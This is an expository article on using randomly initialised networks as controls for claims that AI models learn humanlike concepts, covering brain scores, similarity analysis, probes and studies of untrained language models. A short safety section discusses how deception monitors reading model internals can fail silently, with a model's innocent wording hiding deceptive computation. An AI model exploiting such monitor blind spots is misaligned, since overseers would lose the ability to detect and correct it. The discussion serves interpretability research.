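# Untrained network baselines for claims that AI models learn humanlike concepts

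## What is claimed, and what an untrained network can test

An untrained network baseline is a control for studies that compare artificial neural networks with people. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. If the random version scores nearly as well as the trained one, the score is poor evidence of anything the network learned. The control matters because many studies report that language and vision models have acquired humanlike concepts. Their evidence is usually that a model's internal activity predicts brain recordings, matches human judgments of similarity, or lets a simple classifier read out a concept.

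*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that humanlike conceptual representations "can emerge purely from language prediction". The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B, an open language model from Meta, dictionary-style descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects and recorded its internal activity as it was about to name each one. They used that activity to predict which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out. The predictions matched human choices 52.41 percent of the time. Guessing would match 33.3 percent of the time, and disagreement among the human judges limited the highest attainable score to about 67.67 percent.

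The comparison systems in this test don't show what the same network would have scored before training. They were five sets of word vectors, all trained on text, including FastText, which reached 43.49 percent, and a set of word-sense vectors called DeConf, which reached 49.71 percent. LLaMA3-70B therefore beats older trained systems, but its architecture might score above 33.3 percent even with random weights. Random weights scramble an input without erasing it, and the descriptions of two birds are likely to share the word "bird".

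### Networks, weights and representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a chain of arithmetic steps called layers. A simple layer takes the list of numbers h from the layer before it, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list of weights b, and applies a fixed function f, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a new list, h′ = f(Wh + b). The numbers in h′ are the layer's activations, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input.

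The architecture is everything the designers fix in advance: the number and width of the layers, the function f they use, which layer feeds which, and (in a language model) how information passes between word positions. Random initialization then sets the weights to random draws, typically from a distribution centered on zero, with a spread that keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much over many layers. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to reduce the network's error on some task. LLaMA3-70B was trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

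An untrained network is the same architecture before the first training step. Making one takes little computing because it needs no training. Different random draws of the initial weights give somewhat different networks, so careful researchers make several and report the spread of their scores.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for only some internal patterns of activity. AI researchers commonly use the word more loosely, and in that looser sense a network with random weights has representations too.

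### Three instruments

A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict recorded brain activity. Xu and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from three people who looked at 8,740 images of 720 objects. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity and measures the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The model supplies one representation per object, and for every voxel a regression finds the weighted sum of the model's activations that best predicts the response. The researchers fit this regression on most of the objects and test it on the rest. The score is either the correlation between predicted and measured responses or the fraction of variance that the prediction explains. Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise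 ceiling, from the variation in a voxel's response when the same object comes up again, and they often divide the raw score by it. An explained variance of 0.2 under a ceiling of 0.4 becomes 0.5. The regression is a reason for some caution about the score, because it uses the brain data to fit a separate weight to every activation for every voxel. Some of the predictive accuracy therefore comes from the regression, whether or not the network ever learned anything.

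Representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires no fitting. For each of two systems, such as a network and a group of people, it builds a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of stimuli in a shared set. For 1,854 objects, that is about 1.7 million pairs. The score is the correlation between the two tables, usually a rank correlation, and runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that pairs far apart in one system also tend to be far apart in the other, even if the systems have nothing else in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two sets of representations. Its linear form is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y are matrices holding the two sets, with one row per stimulus and each column's mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if either set is rotated or uniformly scaled.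 Both measures are used to study representational alignment, which *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of different systems agree.

A probe needs only labels, not human recordings. Researchers collect a model's representations of many inputs, label each input with the property of interest, train a small classifier or regression on some of them, and test it on the rest. They report its accuracy, or the variance it explains if the property is a quantity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their company Anthropic, to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker in a dialogue had. On held-out dialogues, where chance accuracy was 6.7 percent, the probe was right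 71 percent of the time when the speaker expressed the emotion and 76 percent when the speaker hid it.

### Four claims that share the same evidence

Papers readily conclude from numbers like these that a model "has" a concept. That statement can mean at least four different things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim, a decoding claim, is that a probe can recover the concept from the representation. Test accuracy supports this directly, but only for data like the test data. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran their 15-emotion probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

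A resemblance claim is about geometry, specifically whether the relations among a model's representations look like those among human concepts. The same researchers computed a separate set of vectors, one for each of 171 emotion words, by averaging the model's activations over stories about that emotion. Across the 45 emotions that overlapped with a human study, the main axis of variation among these vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the next axis at 0.66 with ratings of their intensity. The researchers did not find this very surprising, because they expected that a simple embeddings model, which turns text into vectors, might show similar structure.

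A learning claim is a claim that training produced the decodable concept or the humanlike geometry. "Emerge purely from language prediction" is one example. Because such a claim is about a change, measuring only the finished network cannot establish it.

A use claim holds that the model's behavior depends on the representation. Testing it requires an intervention, because a correlation with human ratings cannot show that dependence. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations while it processed certain activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not necessarily use the representations examined in their study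 during ordinary text generation.

An untrained network tests the learning claim. Suppose a probe reads a concept out of the random network almost as well as out of the trained one. The decoding claim about the trained network survives, since the probe does work there, and so would a resemblance claim in the parallel case. What fails is the inference from either of them to learning. The use claim is untouched, because a comparison of two readout scores contains no information about what either network does with what the probe reads. (Random networks can also serve as controls for interventions, but that is a different experiment.)

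*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for this kind of control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responsive" brain voxels using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. A network with random weights serves the same purpose as the salmon, because anything an analysis finds in it cannot have come from training. The paper counts a mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as a separate failure, such as when researchers can decode a concept from a network and report that the network computes it.

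A layer that fails to beat its random counterpart may still hold the information in question. The same paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the vectors for individual words, and can still read after those vectors pass through random layers. That result shows only that the information was available without the trained layers.

### Training increment and untrained share

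The size of the effect matters more than whether the trained network wins. Let T be the trained network's score, U the untrained network's score under the same analysis, and C the score expected by chance. Two numbers summarize the comparison:

- Training increment = T − U
- Untrained share = (U − C) / (T − C)

For a yes-or-no property with T = 0.86, U = 0.80 and C = 0.50, the increment (T − U) is 0.06, and the untrained share, (U − C) / (T − C), is 0.30 / 0.36, or 83 percent. If a paper reports only the 0.86 and the chance level of 0.50, readers may credit training with all 36 percentage points above chance, even though an untrained network already gets 30 of them.

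Neither the increment nor the untrained share is enough alone. With T = 0.56 and U = 0.50, the increment is again 0.06, but the untrained share is zero because all the accuracy above chance came with training. A high untrained share can also understate the effect of training when scores are close to the maximum possible. If unreliable labels capped accuracy at 0.90 in the first example, training could have added at most 0.10 to the untrained network's score, and it would have added 60 percent of that.

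The share also depends on the scale. Correlations of 0.40 for the trained network and 0.20 for the untrained one give a share of 50 percent when chance is zero. Squaring them, as researchers do when they report explained variance, gives 0.16 and 0.04, and the share falls to 25 percent. Shares from two studies are comparable only if both studies scored the same way. When T is barely above C, the share is mostly noise. For example, a trained score of 0.52 and an untrained score of 0.51 also give 50 percent when chance is 0.50.

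The chance score, C, is 0.50 for a balanced yes-or-no probe and one third for an odd-one-out task. It is harder to determine for CKA, which in its usual form can be well above zero for two unrelated sets of representations if there are few stimuli and many activations. Researchers therefore have to estimate C for CKA by shuffling how the stimuli are paired between the two sets.

For the LLaMA3-70B result, T is 52.41 percent and C is 33.3 percent. Substituting FastText's score for U gives 53 percent, and substituting the DeConf sense vectors' score gives 86 percent. Both systems learned from text, so these are not untrained shares. But they show that much simpler trained systems account for a good part of the model's gain over chance, which means less of that gain can be credited to anything special about a large language model. Measuring how much training itself contributed requires a U from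 the same architecture, tested on the same descriptions.

### Why this matters for AI safety

Some AI safety plans depend on finding concepts inside AI systems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes monitors that would passively read a deployed system's internals, much as content moderation systems work today. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises the hope that researchers could characterize and intervene on representations of harmful concepts such as deception or malice. These plans assume that the concept researchers find is the model's own, and that it is close enough to the human concept to share its name.

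*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the assumption as a conjecture: neural networks of general intelligence have few or no "alien concepts" that are vital to their behavior. An alien concept is one with no workable translation into human terms. If most of a model's concepts were alien, it is not clear how interpretability research could proceed. High brain scores and similarity scores support the conjecture much less if a random network, which has learned no concepts, scores nearly as high.

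In practice, the worry is that a monitor could fail without anyone noticing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that monitors can miss dangerous activity when the internal features they watch do not reliably track the concepts they are labeled with, and that a feature can have a coherent human interpretation without being one the model uses. If a probe for deception does just as well on a random network, which only scrambles the text, its accuracy gives no reason to think it reads anything beyond the wording. The probe might still catch some lies, but an ordinary text filter could probably catch them too. The reason to look inside a model is to catch cases where the wording is innocent but the computation behind it is deceptive.

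## How random weights preserve information about the input

An untrained network is random only in how researchers choose its weights. They draw the weights once and then leave them unchanged, so the network is a fixed function, and the same sentence or photograph always produces the same activations. Similar inputs also produce similar activations, which is less obvious and needs explaining because RSA, brain scores and probes all depend on it.

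### Random projection

The simplest layer is a table of random weights with no bias and no function f. It takes a stimulus, which is a list of d numbers, and turns it into k numbers, each a random weighted sum of the d. For two stimuli x and y, the outputs at any one of the k positions differ by a random weighted sum of the entries of x − y. The square of that difference, suitably scaled, equals the squared distance between x and y on average, but any single square can be far off. Averaging all k squares cancels most of the error. With normally distributed weights, the typical relative error is √(2/k), or about 3.5 percent for k = 1,600.

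The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, turns this averaging into a guarantee that covers every pair of stimuli at once. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove it in the following form. Take any n points and any error e between 0 and 1. If

k ≥ 4 ln n / (e²/2 − e³/3),

then some linear map into k dimensions changes no squared distance by more than a fraction e. For n = 1,000 stimuli and e = 0.2, the numerator is 4 × 6.91 = 27.6 and the denominator is 0.02 − 0.0027 = 0.0173, so k must be about 1,600. All 499,500 squared distances then survive to within 20 percent, and the distances themselves to within about 11 percent.

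The bound does not depend on the original number of dimensions, d, so it is the same even if the stimuli are photographs with a million pixels each. It grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of stimuli, so a million stimuli need only twice as many dimensions as a thousand.

The lemma guarantees that a good map exists, and Dasgupta and Gupta find one by drawing random projections until one works. At this k, their argument shows only that each draw has at least a 1/n chance of approximately preserving the distances between all pairs, and an untrained network is a single draw. But replacing the 4 in the bound with a 6 raises k to about 2,400 and, by the same argument, lowers the chance of any failure among the 1,000 stimuli to below one in a thousand.

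### One wide layer with a nonlinearity

Real layers also apply a function f. The most common textbook choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and so discards about half of the random sums. *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009) derives exactly how a very wide random ReLU layer changes the similarity between two inputs, measured by the cosine r of the angle θ between them. The cosine is 1 if the inputs point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

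The derivation is short. Take two inputs x and y of length 1. Each unit in the layer has a random weight vector w, and its activation for x is max(0, w·x). Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y affects either activation. Within that plane w points in a uniformly random direction φ, measured from x, and its squared length s² averages 2. Before the ReLU, the unit's values for the two inputs are s cos φ and s cos(φ − θ). Both are positive only when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, and everywhere else the product of the two activations is zero. The average product is therefore

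(1/π) ∫ cos φ cos(φ − θ) dφ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π,

with the integral running over that arc. For an input compared with itself, θ is zero and the average is 1/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives the cosine after the layer, which in terms of r is

r′ = [√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)] / π.

The arc-cosine kernel gives the cosine similarity of two stimuli after the layer as a function of r, their cosine similarity before it. Its slope is (π − arccos r)/π, which is positive for every r above −1, so the function is increasing and the layer preserves the order of similarity among pairs. For example, pairs with cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 before the layer have cosines of 0.83, 0.48 and 0.42 after it.

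A wide random layer therefore does not change a rank-based RSA score. If the dissimilarities between raw stimuli, represented as pixels or word counts, have a rank correlation of 0.25 with human judgments, the dissimilarities between the random layer's representations will also have a rank correlation of 0.25, which comes entirely from the stimuli.

The result holds for cosines between inputs of any length, but it holds for ordinary distances only if the inputs have equal length. It is exact only for an infinitely wide layer. In a finite layer, random fluctuations can swap the order of pairs that were nearly tied.

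Does a random layer do more than preserve similarity? Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, thought so. They argued that a random ReLU layer shrinks distances most between inputs separated by small angles. Since members of one category tend to lie at small angles to each other, untrained networks would then pull categories together on their own. That would be an awkward result for anyone who takes tight category clusters as a sign of learning. But Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the proof. The correct average squared distance after the layer is

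½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ, where ψ = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

With the minus sign, the layer keeps between a quarter and a half of each squared distance, and it shrinks distances most between inputs separated by large angles. A random layer of this kind preserves any category structure in the input, though it blurs it slightly.

### What depth does

In a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the map applies once per layer. Two perpendicular inputs (r = 0) have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The table shows this pair and a second pair that starts at r = 0.5.

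| Random ReLU layers | Pair starting at 0 | Pair starting at 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Adding layers never changes the order, but it shrinks the gap by pushing all inputs toward a single direction. In an infinitely wide network, 1 − r eventually shrinks in proportion to the inverse square of the number of layers. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) shows that networks of realistic width degenerate faster and less predictably. By its formulas, the fluctuations that build up over 30 layers in a network 256 units wide typically multiply or divide a small angle by about 1.6. Scores from a single random draw are therefore least reliable for deep, narrow networks.

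Random layers can compress an image and still preserve much of the information in it, however. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) tried to recover pictures from the activations of a 19-layer image network, VGG-19, with random weights. They started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer matched those for the original picture. They recovered a photograph of a monkey with near-photographic accuracy from each of the 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers, and its rough contours from the first two fully connected layers after them. Reconstructions from the trained version of the network were worse, and those from its fifth pooling layer seldom showed even an outline.

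He and colleagues built the random network one layer at a time, keeping at each step whichever of several random draws best reconstructed a reference image. But purely random weights, with no such selection, also beat the trained network on reconstruction error. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same pattern for VGG, using a second network that learned to invert the activations. The error rose steeply with depth for the trained network and only slowly for the random one. (For AlexNet, an older and shallower image network, the two errors were very close.) This suggests that training discards information. A network can classify photographs without keeping the exact position of every hair on a monkey, and random weights can't selectively discard such details. So there is no reason to expect an untrained network to contain less information than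 a trained one. If training helps a probe, it is probably by making the relevant information easier to read.

### What the architecture adds

The discussion so far has assumed that every unit in a layer receives every input number. In such a layer, the similarity of two images depends only on how well they match pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to what people find similar. Most architectures provide a better guide even before training.

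Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Pooling then averages neighboring results or takes the largest. For example, suppose two strips of six pixels each have one bright pixel, in third place in the first strip and fourth place in the second. The strips share no bright pixel, so their cosine is 0, and a fully connected random layer treats them like any other perpendicular pair. But if a convolutional network slides a two-pixel filter with random weights a and b along each strip, applies the ReLU and averages the five results, both strips give (max(0, a) + max(0, b))/5, so the shift doesn't affect the output even though the network is untrained.

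The filter's average depends on how bright pixels are arranged as well as how many there are. When a and b have opposite signs, as they do in half of all random draws, two adjacent bright pixels give a different average from two separated ones. A random convolutional layer with many filters therefore records which local patterns an image contains while partly ignoring where they are. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) extends the kernel analysis to a broad family of architectures, giving each a corresponding rule for comparing inputs. It concludes that the rules for convolutional networks are better suited to vision and sound than those for fully connected networks.

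Language models of the transformer type process one vector per token and use attention to move information between positions. Attention replaces each position's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from that position and the ones before it. With small random weights the averages are nearly even, so each position receives a blurred summary of the words so far. (Sentence length and word position leak into the representations by the same route.)

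Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this blurring loses no information in principle. With probability one, a randomly initialized transformer gives any two different prompts different representations at the last token. They treat the distance between the two representations as a function of the weights. For the smooth components they assume, that function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. They rule out the first case by describing one choice of weights that separates the prompts, in which an attention head attends to the first token where the prompts differ. The theorem guarantees only that the representations are distinct, so they can differ only in the ninth decimal place and be useless to a probe.

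Residual connections help keep the input readable. Each block adds its output to its input, h′ = h + F(h), where F is the block's own computation. The current word's vector therefore remains part of the sum at every layer, alongside the random outputs of the blocks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported results consistent with this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, although they did not test residual connections separately. They broke down the activations of Pythia transformers into simpler features. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the randomized networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. This narrow response is part of the sparse structure that survives random layers.

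### What the readout adds

Brain scores and probes also involve a fitted regression or classifier, which is powerful in its own right. Daniely and colleagues prove that fitting only the last layer of a wide enough random network is sufficient to approximate every function in a rich class defined by the network's kernel. Researchers do the same when they probe an untrained network, since they fit a final layer on top of frozen random ones.

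Cho and Saul paired a regularized linear classifier with kernels that represent infinitely wide random networks of one to six layers. One task was to decide whether a rectangle in a small grayscale image was wider than it was tall. Their best version had an error rate of 22.36 percent on 50,000 test images, and their worst had 25.64 percent. The best trained network on record for the task, a three-layer deep belief net, had 22.50 percent. The trained networks were small by today's standards, and choosing the best of many versions makes the random method look better than it is. Even so, a readout fitted to random features was clearly competitive with trained networks on this task.

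Part of a readout's power comes from sheer dimension, and that part is an illusion. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labeling p points with two labels a linear classifier with N adjustable weights can reproduce perfectly. If the points have no special alignment, the answer is

C(p, N) = 2 × [sum over i from 0 to N − 1 of the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1].

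The four corners of a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, can be given two labels in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A straight line has three adjustable weights, counting its offset, so it can produce C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of these labelings. It cannot produce the two that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. Adding one more number per point makes all C(4, 4) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 labelings possible. For example, the added number could be the output of a ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). This output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners, so x₁ + x₂ minus twice the output is 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 at the other two corners. Almost any other added number would also work, provided it is not a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant.

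Orhan (2014) gives a short proof of the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. A linear classifier can reproduce exactly half of all labelings when there are twice as many points as weights, and all of them when there are no more points than weights. A linear probe on 1,600 activations can therefore sort 1,000 stimuli perfectly into any two groups, even groups assigned by coin flips. In this setting, accuracy on the data used to fit the probe is uninformative, whether the network is trained or untrained.

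Testing on held-out data exposes that kind of success. Cover also asked when the labels of existing points determine the label of a new one. For four points in the plane, 8 of the 14 separable labelings leave a fifth point ambiguous, because lines that correctly separate the four can put the fifth on either side. When there are no more points than dimensions, a new point is always ambiguous. However, Cover set aside any tendency of points in the same category to cluster, which real stimuli do.

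Regularization is what lets a readout use that bunching. Ridge regression, a standard choice for brain scores, picks the weights w that minimize

Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where hᵢ is the representation of stimulus i, yᵢ is the measured response and λ sets the price of large weights. When w is small, two stimuli with similar representations must get similar predictions. The regression then does well on held-out stimuli if similar stimuli really do evoke similar responses.

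Random layers preserve real similarities among the stimuli, so an untrained network can still score well when the readout is regularized and tested on held-out data. These precautions keep the readout from relying on coincidences, but it can still use the real similarities. If photographs of faces have similar pixels and also evoke similar brain responses, a regression on random features can predict the response to a new face.

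### What random weights cannot supply

Giryes and colleagues note that a random network's weights do not depend on labels. More generally, such a network has no information beyond its input. An untrained language model assigns each token an independent random vector, and in a space of many dimensions independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular. "Dog" is therefore about as far from "puppy" as it is from "carburetor". Random layers can preserve the fact that two sentences share a word, but they have no information about which different words are related. In embedding-preserving randomization, researchers randomize only the layers and keep the trained token vectors. "Dog" and "puppy" then start out close together, and the random layers pass this similarity on. Because the similarity came from training, a high score for such a network cannot be attributed to architecture alone. Nikolaou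 and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two tokens with identical vectors are indistinguishable at every later layer, whatever the weights.

Other distinctions are present in the input but too tangled for a linear readout to recover. The arc-cosine kernel gives a way to measure this. As a power series, which Daniely and colleagues include in a table of such kernels, it reads

r′ = 1/π + r/2 + r²/2π + r⁴/24π + …

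The term in rᵏ corresponds to products of k input numbers. At r = 1 the terms add up to 1, and the first three account for 0.977. So one wide random ReLU layer puts almost all its weight on a constant, the inputs and their pairwise products. Higher-order products make up the remaining 2.3 percent, and a regularized readout will make little use of them unless it is trained on a great many examples.

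Some targets get no weight at all. For example, the label might be the product of three inputs that are each +1 or −1. Flipping all three signs then flips the label. The ReLU function max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The |z|/2 part does not change when the signs flip, so it cannot help predict the label. The z/2 part is a weighted sum of the inputs, and no weighted sum classifies all eight cases correctly. A single random ReLU layer without bias terms therefore fails on this label at any width. Cover's theorem does not apply, because the layer's activations for the eight inputs have the kind of special alignment that the theorem excludes. Adding a second random layer gives the product some weight, but only about 3 percent of the total.

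In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by experiment for a wider range of networks. They drew random weights for many small architectures, computed each network's output over a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly it varied. Networks with ReLU units almost always produced smooth, slowly varying functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Residual connections and layer normalization, which rescales the activations at each layer, also made the functions smoother, while multiplying activations together, as attention does, made them vary more rapidly. An untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also generated fairly simple and compressible sequences of tokens.

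Random networks don't always compute smooth functions, though. With tanh or sine units in place of ReLUs, the functions became much more complex as the weights grew. An untrained baseline for those networks therefore depends on the scale of the initial weights as well as the architecture, and papers that report one should state the scale.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks to answer a yes-or-no question about the remainder when a sum of integers is divided by some number M. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum increases. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because all of these networks' weights were trained, while a probe on an untrained network adjusts only the last layer. But if full training did not overcome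 the bias toward smooth functions, a regularized readout on frozen random features is unlikely to. An untrained ReLU network should therefore score close to chance on a concept that works like a remainder, where small changes to the input keep reversing the answer. This makes a high score from a trained network better evidence of learning.

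## Untrained language models as predictors of brain activity

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) mainly investigated which properties make a language model good at predicting the brain's response to language. It compared 43 models with recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening to English, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions of every model, whose weights were still at their initial random values.

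The models ranged from GloVe, a fixed table with one vector per word, through recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running state forward, to transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. The recordings came from three earlier experiments that later studies have kept reusing. In Pereira2018, people in an fMRI scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. In Fedorenko2016, patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain read sentences one word at a time. In Blank2014, people in a scanner listened to stories of about five minutes each. The analysis covered only the language network, a set of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonsense words.

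For each model, Schrimpf and colleagues took the layer that best predicted the brain recordings and divided its correlation with them by the noise ceiling. The ceilings were low (0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for Fedorenko2016 and 0.20 for Blank2014), so a score of 100 percent on Pereira2018 is a raw correlation of about 0.32. The largest GPT-2 model, GPT2-xl, scored close to 100 percent on the first two datasets and 32 percent on the third. With random weights it still averaged about 51 percent across the three, which Schrimpf and colleagues describe as only about 20 percent lower than the trained network. The untrained network therefore reached about 72 percent of the trained score if they mean percentage points, or 80 percent if they mean a fifth of the trained score.

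Across all 43 models, training raised scores by 53 percent on average. A model with that gain scores about 65 percent as high before training as after. The gain was largest on Pereira2018. On the other two datasets, training left some models' scores unchanged and lowered others.

Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that architecture matters. Models that did well before training also tended to do well after it (r = 0.74). They suggested that if training a model is like a child's learning, then human cortex "might already provide a sufficiently rich structure" for learning language quickly. Engineers' process of trying architectures and keeping the best would then resemble evolution. To check whether the number of dimensions alone explained the results, the researchers gave each word a random vector as long as GPT2-xl's and left out the layers. This control scored below 15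 percent. Untrained models also did well on a version of RSA, which involves no fitted readout.

These checks show that the regression alone did not produce the untrained scores, but not that the architectures resemble the brain. A random network preserves similarities among its inputs, and a good score may mean only that the architecture preserves the ones that matter for this test.

### Words that recur

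*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) reports a more controlled comparison on more people. The researchers used fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes each. They trained their own small versions of GloVe, GPT-2, BERT and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) on the same text, with the same vocabulary size. They tested each regression on a whole run left out of its training data, so the split was contiguous.

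Every untrained model predicted brain activity better than chance. The table gives average correlations, not divided by a noise ceiling, in the quarter of voxels that responded most consistently across listeners.

| Model | Untrained | Gain from training | Approximate untrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.063 | 0.015 | 81% |
| LSTM | 0.063 | 0.031 | 67% |
| BERT | 0.056 | 0.044 | 56% |
| GPT-2 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 51% |

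(The shares are approximate because the untrained transformer scores are for four-layer versions and the gains are for two-layer versions.)

The best untrained models were the LSTM and GloVe. An untrained GloVe is a list of random vectors, one per word, with essentially no architecture. Pasquiou and colleagues attribute its success to repeated words. "The" always has the same random vector, so a regression fitted on seven runs can estimate how a voxel responds to "the" and use that estimate in the held-out run. An untrained transformer mixes each word with its neighbors, so the vector for "the" changes with context, which makes its occurrences harder to match across runs. Pasquiou and colleagues conclude that untrained models mostly capture the similarity of brain responses to words that occur in both the training and the test data.

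On this account, the untrained score depends on the stimuli and the listeners, and the architecture can only lower it. The effects of adding layers fit this account. Going from one layer to four barely changed the scores of the untrained LSTM and BERT and lowered untrained GPT-2's score by 0.006, but it raised trained GPT-2's score by 0.02.

The regions that the untrained LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT all predicted best overlapped by only 18 percent with the regions where all three gained most from training. Training therefore does not simply add more of what random weights already provide. The regions with the largest gains resembled those where the trained LSTM, which uses context, outperformed the trained GloVe, which does not.

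### The case for architecture

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) present the strongest version of the architectural account in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*. They built up an untrained transformer block one component at a time and measured brain alignment, their term for the brain score, at each step. They used a method from neuroscience to choose which activations to use, showing each network sentences and strings of nonsense words and keeping the 4,096 units that responded most selectively to sentences.

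The vector for a sentence's last token alone scored close to zero, and passing it through further random layers didn't help. Adding attention raised the score sharply. Averaging all the token vectors gave nearly the same result. Using more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own random weights) raised the score further, as did running the block twice.

The tokenizer was the other component that raised the score. Byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word is several. The network scored higher with this method than with a tokenizer that gave each word one token. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens gives the network information about how frequent a word is, and human readers are sensitive to word frequency. The untrained network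 therefore has some information about language, because the tokenizer's vocabulary comes from statistics of real text. Researchers who randomize "all the weights" normally leave the tokenizer in place.

The resulting network, called SUMA, had an average raw correlation of 0.32 across five datasets, compared with 0.21 for trained GPT2-xl and 0.15 for untrained GPT2-xl. The untrained version of LLaMA-2-7B scored higher (0.24) than the trained one (0.18). AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that the human language system may work like SUMA, as a shallow, generic encoder that turns words into features, which a trained decoder elsewhere uses to produce language.

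SUMA's selected units also responded to sentences, scrambled sentences, sentences of nonsense words and scrambled nonsense in a pattern like that of the brain's language regions. The units helped with language modeling too. A single trainable transformer block reached a perplexity (a measure of next-word prediction error, where lower is better) of 22.17 with SUMA's selected units as input, compared with 60.26 with the raw random token vectors. With two trainable blocks the gap was smaller, at 16.51 compared with 20.22.

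The combined models also predicted human reading times better than any earlier model, with a correlation of about 0.45. The same trainable blocks reached 0.44 to 0.45 without SUMA, so SUMA added little to this result.

The main weakness of the proposal is that the researchers used three of the five datasets to choose SUMA's design. On the two they had set aside, SUMA did best on one, in which people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, but scored only 0.19 on the other, Tuckute2024, a set of 1,000 varied single sentences. Trained GPT-2 models scored between 0.29 and 0.37 on Tuckute2024, and trained LLaMA-2 models scored up to 0.34. The researchers also report that untrained models did well on Fedorenko2016 even when each sentence was replaced with a random sequence of tokens of the right length, so those models' scores on that dataset can't reflect much about the sentences.

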